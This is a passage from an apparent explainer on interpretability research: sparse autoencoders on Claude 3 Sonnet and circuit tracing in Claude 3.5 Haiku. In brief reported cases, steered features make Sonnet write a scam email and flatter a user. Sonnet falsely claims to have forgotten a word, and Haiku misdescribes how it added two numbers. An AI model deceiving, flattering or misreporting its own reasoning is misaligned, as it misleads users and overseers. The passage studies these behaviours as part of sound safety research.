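After the low scores for single neurons, many researchers turned to directions that combine several neurons. They find these directions with a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In the best-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted millions of directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic had released that March.

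Templeton and colleagues call these units features, and other researchers call them latents. The word "feature" implies that each unit matches a property the model itself represents. Critics dispute this, so "unit" is the safer word.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers, an encoder and a decoder. Its input is an activation vector x from the model, such as the residual stream at one token. The encoder gives each unit i an activation

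fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is the unit's list of weights and bᵢ is an offset. Because of the ReLU, a unit can be completely inactive. The decoder then tries to rebuild the input from the active units:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to unit i and c is a fixed vector. Researchers call the whole set of directions a dictionary, and it usually contains many more directions than x has dimensions.

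Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to reduce the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy x perfectly while keeping thousands of units active, and the directions would probably have no particular meaning. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction. Without this factor, the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing x̂.

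As an example, take activations with two dimensions and a dictionary of three directions, each of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

Let c be zero, and suppose that training has produced the encoder

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁), f₃ = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 9).

For the activation vector x = (3, 4), the three sums are −1, −2 and 5, so the ReLU outputs activations of 0, 0 and 5. The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs x exactly, so the loss of 5λ comes entirely from the penalty. An encoder that used the first two directions, with activations of 3 and 4, would also reconstruct x exactly, but its loss would be 7λ. Training therefore favours the encoding with one active unit.

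The penalty also makes SAEs of this kind systematically underestimate activations, a problem researchers call shrinkage. For example, with λ = 1, lowering f₃ from 5 to 4.5 gives the vector (2.7, 3.6), which has a squared error of 0.25, but reduces the total loss from 5 to 4.75. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each input.

The sparse autoencoder's loss rewards only accurate reconstruction with little feature activity, so researchers have to check separately whether the resulting directions correspond to human concepts or affect the model's output.

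### From one layer to a commercial model

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had tried the method in October 2023 on a one-layer transformer, the model in *Towards Monosemanticity* whose median neuron suggested no hypothesis. Anthropic's 2024 announcement, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, lists some of the features they found, including ones for DNA sequences, uppercase text, surnames in citations and function arguments in Python. These were coherent but rather shallow, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model.

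Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream is also convenient because it sums the outputs of all earlier layers, which combines the parts of a feature that different layers produce.

| SAE | Units | Share inactive on all of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,048,576 | About 2% |
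| Medium | 4,194,304 | About 35% |
| Large | 33,554,432 | About 65% |

The large SAE therefore had only about 12 million working units. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 units were active on an average token. The rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the units may fail to capture up to 35% of it.

The features differed from the model's individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features from the small SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Claude 3 Opus also wrote labels for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the labels to predict activations. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the share of interpretable features at just under half, and adds that Claude's role in interpreting them complicates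 this figure.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

One unit in the large SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations come from references to the bridge, while weaker ones also come from similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the label fitted the text for about 1,000 activations, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). The label fitted very well for strong activations.

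These ratings measure precision. Recall was harder to measure because the team had no unbiased collection of text about the bridge. As a basic check, they tested the feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in parentheses. In every example, it had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, though the team trained the SAE only on text.

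These tests are strong evidence against a label such as "the words 'Golden Gate'", since a unit tied to English spelling would not respond to Greek or to a photograph. The SAE has other units, including one for phrases that contain "Golden Gate" and one for the word "bridge" in several languages.

To test the unit's effect, the researchers fixed its activation at a chosen value v. They changed that one activation in the decoder's sum and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so the model continued with

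x + (v − fᵢ(x))dᵢ.

The researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation at every token, leaving the rest of the activation vector unchanged. When asked about its physical form, Sonnet normally answers that it has none because it is an AI model. With the feature fixed at this value, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself".

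Anthropic put this altered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending ten dollars on the bridge's toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge in fog.

The steering result is good evidence for the label, because the researchers chose the label by looking only at what activates the unit, and the unit's effect matched it even in conversations where the unit would have been inactive. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, as with the sentiment neuron. Templeton and colleagues usually needed such values to get interesting results, perhaps because related units normally act together and the researchers were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much Sonnet relies on the unit when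 someone asks an ordinary question about San Francisco.

### Ablating units in a chain of reasoning

Ablation gives better evidence of how the model normally uses a feature, since it removes activity that is already there. The researchers had Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The right answer is Sacramento, and the most likely wrong one was Albany. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much Sonnet's preference for Sacramento over Albany changed. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are sensible steps towards the answer.

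They then asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The units for Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects, but the units for California and Los Angeles now had little effect. This is what one would expect if the model uses each unit for the concept in its label.

A unit's activation was a poor guide to its effect. On the first prompt, the Lakers unit was only the 70th most active and the California unit the 97th, so someone who read only the labels of the most active units would have missed most of the reasoning. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a somewhat favourable example. On some other prompts, the same method found only units related to the wording of the input or to the output, possibly because the important steps happened in other layers.

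### A unit for errors in code

A unit in the small SAE became active when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It also responded to similar mistakes in the programming languages C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. "Errors in code" is a much better label for the unit than "typo", because it did not respond to "rihgt" in an English sentence but did respond to division by zero and to function calls with invalid inputs. The researchers suspect that other units respond to other kinds of error, so this one probably doesn't cover them all.

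Steering the unit changed what Sonnet predicted a program would do:

- With correct code and the unit at three times its maximum, Sonnet invented an error message.
- With faulty code and the unit at minus five times its maximum, Sonnet gave the output that the program would have produced without the mistake.
- When the researchers also added a prompt for another line of code, Sonnet rewrote the program correctly.

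The last result depended on the exact wording of the input. The first two matter more because they show effects in opposite directions. A unit that merely disrupted the model when set to an extreme value might cause false error messages, but it would be unlikely to make Sonnet calculate the right answer from faulty code.

Another unit responds to functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function to do the adding. The researchers gave Sonnet a function that multiplies its inputs and asked what it returns for 1 and 2. Sonnet correctly answered 2. When they fixed the unit at five times its maximum activation, Sonnet answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum. So "addition" describes both what activates the unit and how the unit affects Sonnet's answer.

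### Units for deception, flattery and scams

The SAEs also contain units for lying, seeking power, biological weapons, flattery and security holes in software. Several of them affect Sonnet's behaviour. Sonnet normally refuses to write an email asking for money under false pretences, but it wrote one when the researchers fixed a unit for scam emails at ten times its maximum. When they fixed a unit for flattery at five times its maximum, Sonnet told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched genius.

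These units are not evidence that Sonnet is deceptive. A model trained on novels and news reports will have learned about liars, and it needs some representation of scams to warn people about them. Templeton and colleagues distinguish knowing about lies from being able to lie and from actually lying. Steering provides evidence about the ability to lie, because it shows that the model can do so when someone alters its activations. To find out whether Sonnet lies in normal use, researchers would have to check when the units activate without steering and whether the model then uses them to mislead someone.

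Active features can be hard to interpret. When researchers asked Sonnet about itself, the most active features included ones for ghosts, being trapped, and artificial intelligence that threatens humanity. These are not necessarily alarming, since a model could use the feature for threatening AI to explain that it is harmless, and the one for ghosts to say that it has no body.

Templeton and colleagues found one case that resembles catching a falsehood. They asked Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer can't do, and it claimed to have done so. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When they fixed that feature at twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Fixing a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The result is intriguing, but it comes from a single prompt, and the inner conflict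 feature would be a poor lie detector because it also responds to stories about people with dilemmas. The researchers say they have not shown that any of these features are useful for safety.

The dictionary reveals little about Sonnet's purpose either. Features for bridges, immunology and betrayal reflect the range of text in its training, and a model built for some other use could have them too. The strongest hint comes from a feature that responds to dialogue and to assistants. It was reliably active on prompts in Sonnet's usual chat format, although the SAE's training data contained no such prompts. When the team fixed the feature at minus two times its maximum and asked Sonnet who it was, Sonnet said it was a person. The feature probably helps to maintain the assistant persona that Anthropic wanted. But it also responds to interviews and to characters in games, so an interpreter who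 didn't know how people used Sonnet might have just labelled it "dialogue".

### SAEs of different sizes

Researchers choose how many units a dictionary has, and that choice changes what they find. The small SAE has one unit for San Francisco, which corresponds to two units in the medium SAE and eleven in the large one. Researchers call this feature splitting. If a larger SAE only gave the same list in more detail, this would do little harm.

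Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that it does more than this. They asked whether SAEs give a list of units that is complete, unique and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 units, and moved units from one SAE to another. If adding a unit to a smaller SAE improved its reconstructions, the unit carried information the smaller SAE lacked. If it made them worse, the unit duplicated information the smaller SAE already had.

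They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. When they added units from the 1,536-unit SAE to the 768-unit one, those with a similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller SAE mostly helped, which suggests that the smaller SAE had missed some information. There were 657 of these, over two fifths of the larger SAE's units. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3.

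To see whether units can be broken down, the team trained another SAE on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 units. This "meta-SAE" described each direction as a combination of about four out of 2,304 more basic ones. A unit for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a unit's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right unit out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

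The sparsity penalty helps explain such combinations. In the worked example, suppose d₁ means "blue" and d₂ means "square", so d₃ means "blue square". The penalty is lower for one activation of 5 than for activations of 3 and 4, so it favours d₃ even if the model handles colour and shape separately. With three colours and three shapes, a large SAE may learn nine combinations where a small one learns the six basic properties.

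Leask and colleagues still recommend using SAEs, but suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That means giving up the hope that a dictionary lists the model's own concepts. Their evidence is limited, since it comes from two fairly small models. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so part of the Einstein direction may still be specific to Einstein.

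The Sonnet dictionaries were incomplete too. Sonnet can name every London borough, but the team found units for only about 60% of them in the large SAE. A concept was likely to get its own unit only if it was common enough in the training text. By this trend, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working units. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding all the features with their method would take much more computation than training Sonnet.

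### A unit for words that start with S

A general unit can also have unexpected gaps. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE unit for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, that seemed to respond to words starting with S. It did so fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81 out of 1, but it was inactive on the word "short".

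A unit for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction mostly represented other things and was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main unit's was. But its activation was about five times as strong, so it added roughly the same amount of that direction to the residual stream. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than ablating any other unit did. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the unit and ablated the rest, the large effect disappeared. The unit for "short" had replaced the general "starts with S" unit for this one word, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption.

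The sparsity penalty also encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "short" contains one unit of each. Using two separate SAE units adds 2λ to the loss. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single unit for that sum adds only about 1.41λ and reconstructs the word equally well. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by switching off the "starts with S" unit whenever the word is "short".

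Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation with a simulation. They invented four features and trained an SAE with four units on random mixtures of them. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more common one, the unit for the common feature did not respond when both were present, and the rarer feature's unit pointed along the sum of the two. The other two units were unaffected. The researchers also tested hundreds of language-model SAEs and found absorption in all of them.

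Such gaps are a serious problem for anyone using a unit as an alarm. A unit labelled "deception" might respond to most lies but miss one kind because a more specific unit responds to that kind instead. Looking at the texts that activate the unit most would not reveal the gap. The Golden Gate Bridge unit could have gaps too, since testing it on one Wikipedia sentence in each language can't rule them out.

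Absorption moves information to another unit without losing it, so a classifier that reads several units can recover some of it. Ordinary splitting is often harmless. Chanin and colleagues, for example, found separate units for lowercase and uppercase L, and both were easy to identify. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a version of the absorption measure that also detects cases where several units absorb the information. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity does not seem to be enough to remove absorption.

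### Simpler methods for known concepts

Someone who already knows which concept they want doesn't need an SAE. They can collect examples with and without the concept, subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first, and use the difference as a direction for detection or steering. On the AxBench benchmark (2025), simple baselines steered models and detected concepts better than SAEs did. Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about detection the same year. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments, too, no SAE unit matched a linear probe trained directly on the letters.

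Templeton and colleagues had made their own small comparison, using seven concepts for which steering an SAE unit worked. For each concept, they computed a direction as a difference of averages from the one or two examples that had been enough to find the unit. This simple direction worked about as well as the SAE unit for two concepts, gender bias and agreement. For the other five, including secrecy, flattery and errors in code, only the SAE unit steered the model usefully. The comparison was biased towards the SAE, because it had already succeeded on these concepts and the other method had almost no data. The researchers expected that simpler methods might do as well or better with more examples.

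Peng and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results and argue that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. For example, few people would have thought to build a detector for inner conflict before asking Sonnet to forget a word, but a feature for it appeared in a list of active features.

Researchers studying a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello first looked for a representation of which squares held black or white pieces, but the network represented which held the current player's pieces or the opponent's. A method that requires people to name the concept first can fail because they name the wrong one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require this, but it can still miss features. Robert Aizi reported in 2024 that SAEs found only nine of 180 features of the board in an Othello network.

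Peng and colleagues argue persuasively that SAEs have an advantage in finding unexpected concepts, but success at this is harder to judge. A researcher can measure how well a unit detects a known concept, but there is no list of right answers for an unexpected one. The researcher has to confirm the discovery by other means, such as new examples, ablation or a probe built after the SAE has suggested what to look for.

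### Transformers with random weights

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of randomly initialised transformers and automatically scored the labels given to the SAEs' units. The units scored about as well as units from trained transformers. Adebayo and colleagues had used the same kind of control on heatmaps and found that some methods produced similar heatmaps for trained and randomised models.

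A transformer with random weights still receives real text, and it turns the same token into the same starting vector every time. An SAE can therefore find a unit for the word "bridge", and a judge can label it correctly, even though the transformer has learned nothing about bridges. Good label scores, including the detection scores common in recent work, can come from patterns in the text that remain after random processing.

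This control makes a large share of interpretable units weaker evidence that an SAE has found what the model learned. It is a much smaller problem for the most thoroughly tested units in Sonnet. A random network would not be expected to give similar activations to a Greek sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge and a photograph of it. Steering also couldn't make it claim to be a bridge, because it can't write sensible sentences. These tests depend on what Sonnet learned, but the researchers ran them on only a tiny fraction of the units. For the rest, a fair report would give the score from a random transformer next to the score from the trained one.

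### Subspaces that reappear

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same activations from different random starts, can also learn different units. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each unit was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The unstable units, those unlikely to have one, each had little effect on the model, which might suggest that they were noise.

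But the unstable units were concentrated in relatively low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear from run to run. A subspace is a part of the activation space such as a line or a plane. Suppose the model stores something in a plane and uses all directions within it about equally. One SAE might describe the plane with axes pointing north and east, while another might use northeast and northwest. No axis in the first matches one in the second, yet both cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with known true features, where the SAEs found the right subspaces but not the same individual directions within them.

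The circles in the network that adds numbers are a reason to expect such cases, because a circle takes up two dimensions and no single direction in its plane is the feature. Leask and colleagues mention similar work on GPT-2, which found a cluster of SAE units that together arrange the days of the week in a cycle. Labelling these units one at a time would split up the cycle and could easily hide it.

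The finding partly answers the complaint that SAEs give arbitrary results, since a researcher can train several and keep what they have in common. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the distinct units from several runs to build more stable SAEs that explained as much variance as before. For the unstable units, however, the subspace is reproducible but the individual directions are not, so the finding doesn't support the original hope for single directions with single meanings. It also doesn't show that the model computes with that subspace, which would require changing the activations within it.

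### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Researchers now treat SAEs more as a source of hypotheses than as a way to identify a model's concepts directly. Hu and colleagues accept that SAE units can be easier to interpret than neurons, but think the evidence doesn't single out one set of units as the model's mechanisms.

Cammarata's case for neurons is another reason to question SAEs, but it applies less to the residual stream, the part of Sonnet that Templeton and colleagues studied. The residual stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, so an interpreter needs some method for choosing directions.

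People still use SAEs and related methods when they don't know in advance what they will find. These methods helped fill gaps in the family of curve detectors and show which units different visual tasks rely on, and auditors have used them to look for a language model's hidden objective. Elana Simon and James Zou (2025) applied them to models trained on proteins, where the units might suggest biological patterns that nobody has described. Hu and colleagues point out that such a pattern is at first only a hypothesis about biology, because the model may have learned something that holds in its data but not in living cells. Testing the hypothesis requires evidence independent of the model.

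## How Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme

A sparse autoencoder can show which features are active in a model, but not how those features affect one another. When Templeton and colleagues ablated Sonnet's features for Kobe Bryant and California, they measured each feature's effect on the answer, but not its effect on the other features. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a way to trace these links. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The best-known result is that Haiku often represents possible rhymes for a line of verse before it writes the line's first word.

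### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder, unlike a sparse autoencoder, predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The predicted output of the third layer, for example, is

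ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activations of the features that read at layers 1, 2 and 3, and each D holds the directions that those features write into layer 3. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs of all the layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses a fair amount.

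Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder gives a replacement model. In a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy ones. They don't give a comparable figure for Haiku.

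A replacement that disagrees this often is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. At each layer, they add an error term that corrects the transcoder's mistakes but that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) at their original values. These changes guarantee that the local model's outputs match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

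### Tracing contributions from feature to feature

Once the attention patterns and the model's rescaling steps are fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. If a source feature s has activation aₛ and the weight from s to a target feature t is wₛₜ, its contribution is

Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ.

These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. The target feature adds them up and outputs the total if it exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise.

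Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". With invented numbers, a feature that promotes "Austin" might receive 2 from a Texas feature, 3 from a feature that promotes capitals, and −1 from an error term, for a total of 4. If the threshold is 2.5, the feature is active. Without the Texas feature, the total would be 2 and the "Austin" feature would be inactive.

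A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it and then group similar features by hand. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. The simplified graph is a hypothesis about Haiku, which they test by changing the features in Haiku itself. For the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct edge from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to combine two-step reasoning with a simple association.

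### A couplet about a rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. Features on "it" activate features for the rhyming sound, and these activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline. The "rabbit" features then contribute to features at the end of the second line that promote the word itself. The researchers had expected the model to improvise. A model that writes one token at a time could write anything sensible and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

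To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a "green" feature they had found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline, several words before Haiku had to produce that word.

The "rabbit" features also affect the words in between. In the graph for the word "like", they contribute to features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. When it rewrote the whole line, it used a different sentence structure to reach the new ending.

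They then activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, whatever each poem was about. Haiku ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. Many of the published successes don't rhyme. For instance, after a first line ending in "light", Haiku wrote a line ending in "verdant green". Activating the feature at the newline could therefore override the rhyme, which is hard to explain if Haiku chooses its last word only on reaching it. One line shown as a success ends in "timid hare", which raises a small doubt about how strictly the team counted. It also suggests that the feature represents rabbits and not just the word "rabbit".

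The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for some words, or Haiku may sometimes write a line without planning its rhyme.

### Planning and next-token prediction

The interventions are evidence that the newline features influence the line rather than merely forecast how it will end, because changing a mere forecast would not change the line. Haiku also represents two candidate last words at once, and which of them is stronger affects both the last word and the words leading up to it. This is planning in a fairly modest sense, since it extends only one line ahead and doesn't require that Haiku be aware of anything.

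Pretraining can reward a model for planning a rhyme, even though it scores the model only on the next token. The training text includes verse by people who planned their rhymes. A poet who has "rabbit" in mind writes towards it, so a model that has guessed "rabbit" by the end of the first line can better predict the words that lead up to it. Later tokens also draw on the newline's activations through attention, so training adjusts the weights that produced those activations to reduce errors on the later tokens.

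This is a plausible account of why the mechanism exists, but the graphs don't test it. They come from the finished model, which had also been through further training after pretraining. Copies saved during training would be better evidence, as they were for the network that learned to add mod 113. The rhyme does show that Haiku sometimes prepares for more than the next word, so an interpreter who concluded from the training objective alone that it never does would have been wrong.

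### Where attribution graphs fail

The couplet is one of the successful cases, but Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Attention causes many of the failures. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give Haiku a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how attention found the word that had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to features for the letter B but doesn't show how Haiku determined that 1945 was right.

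Error terms can also hide the important steps. The researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. They could not trace why, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

The features may also match an MLP layer's outputs without computing them the way the layer does. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. This made the result easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. The sparsity penalty can encourage such shortcuts because it may be smaller for one feature that writes to many layers than for a chain of features.

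When the team made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the two diverged considerably over further layers. The finer details of a graph are therefore less reliable than its overall structure. For the couplet, the safest evidence is the change in the lines Haiku wrote, because it doesn't depend on whether every edge in the graph is right.

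### Looking for plans in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the couplet experiment exactly, because Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also criticises the published account of the newline test for omitting the steering strength and the probabilities without steering. Other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download.

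Planning seems to appear in larger models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) steered features in the Qwen3 family for the rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed the second line's rhyme and the words before it, but the researchers found no strong evidence that the models wrote towards a particular ending. The result supports half of the claim about Haiku, but it isn't fully independent because Ameisen also worked on the Anthropic papers.

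*Where's the Plan?* (2026) instead used probes trained on 1,000 couplets that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote. The probes found a signal for the coming rhyme at the newline only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested. As with BERT, the probes don't show that the models use this signal, but the result agrees with the other study's finding about model size.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, propose a test of whether a model writes towards its ending. They steer a model towards a rhyme, keep the middle of the line it then writes, and let it choose the last word again. If the middle leads up to the planned word, the model should choose that word more often than it does after other lines. Jacopin repeated their steering on three of their 23 models and found that it lowered one Llama model's rhyme rate from 60% to 30% but raised a Gemma model's.

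In his own experiments, Jacopin tested four small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and did not find a plan at the newline. When he steered there to inject a word and let a model write the next line, the word usually came out at once. In one set of runs, it was the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, while the rhyme at the end did not change. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", where "around" was the injected word and "about" was the poem's own rhyme.

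He chose his features by the words they promote, not by tracing a graph, so they could have been the wrong ones. He therefore also ran a test that needs no features, on only one model, Gemma 2 2B. He took two poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each, and replaced the newline's entire residual stream in one with that of the other. The next line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could easily produce.

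Jacopin calls his result a boundary condition, not a refutation, which seems right because the signs of planning elsewhere come from larger models. He also found that steering with random features had most of its effect at one position, the token just before the output. A single effective position is therefore weak evidence of planning on its own. The Haiku result is stronger evidence because the position was a whole line away from the rhyme.

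### Adding 36 and 59

A poem has no right answer, so it is hard to say exactly what each feature should do. But there are only 10,000 addition problems with two numbers below 100, so the researchers could plot each feature's activation on all of them.

Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to one for "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and Haiku gives that answer.

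The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table. The transcoder needs such entries because a feature that reads the two numbers directly cannot, for example, respond only to pairs that sum to 5. Such a feature adds one amount for each number, g(a) + h(b), and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. To respond to every pair that sums to 5, it would need both g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) to exceed the threshold. But g(1) + h(3) and g(2) + h(4) have the same combined total, so at least one of them would exceed it too, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. An intermediate step that recognises particular pairs solves this problem.

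The researchers tested the two paths by reversing the sign of some features' activations:

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The last-digit path weakens, the size path stays mostly intact, and Haiku answers 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | Haiku answers 91 |
| "Near 30" and "near 59" | The size path weakens and the last-digit path stays intact |
| "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | The answers spread over a range of about five |

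The separation of the paths is a stronger result than the exact numbers, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the latter. Adding 9 to itself would explain Haiku's answer of 98, but by that logic the second test should have given 92, and it did not.

The same feature for 6 and 9 is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so the year of publication must be 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. This is good evidence about the feature's role, because the feature contributes the same step in two very different settings. The team at first mislabelled such features as "the sum ends in 5", based on the text that activated them, and corrected the labels only with the plots of all 10,000 sums.

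### Asking the model how it did the sum

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in a conversation, then asked how it got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for "95" in this conversation contained the same kinds of feature as before, with no sign of a carry.

The answer 98 in the table would not rule out carrying, since 39 + 59 is also 98. But in the method children learn at school, the tens depend on the carry from the ones, whereas Haiku's features for the size of the sum stayed mostly active when the researchers disrupted the last digit. Haiku correctly reports that 6 and 9 matter together, but the rest of its account is wrong or at least badly incomplete.

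This is probably because Haiku learned to calculate and to explain calculations in separate ways. Its training text includes many explanations of addition in which people carry the 1, but nothing that describes the features Haiku developed in training. Its reply is therefore a good prediction of what a person would say, and an interpreter should test it like any other proposed label. A single sum isn't enough to establish how often such explanations are wrong.

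### Representations that a model can put into words

A model seems able to report some of its internal activity. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for this reportable activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates what a given activation would tend to make the model say, now or later.

The researchers measure how a slight change to the residual stream at layer ℓ would change the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. These effects form a matrix called a Jacobian. They average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix Jₗ, which leaves out effects peculiar to one context. For an activation vector h, the lens then gives every word in the vocabulary a score,

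W · norm(Jₗh),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and W holds its output weights. The words with the highest scores describe the activation.

Researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Sonnet answered, "Soccer" scored highly in the lens. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", Sonnet named rugby. This is partly to be expected, because the lens finds directions by their effect on what the model says.

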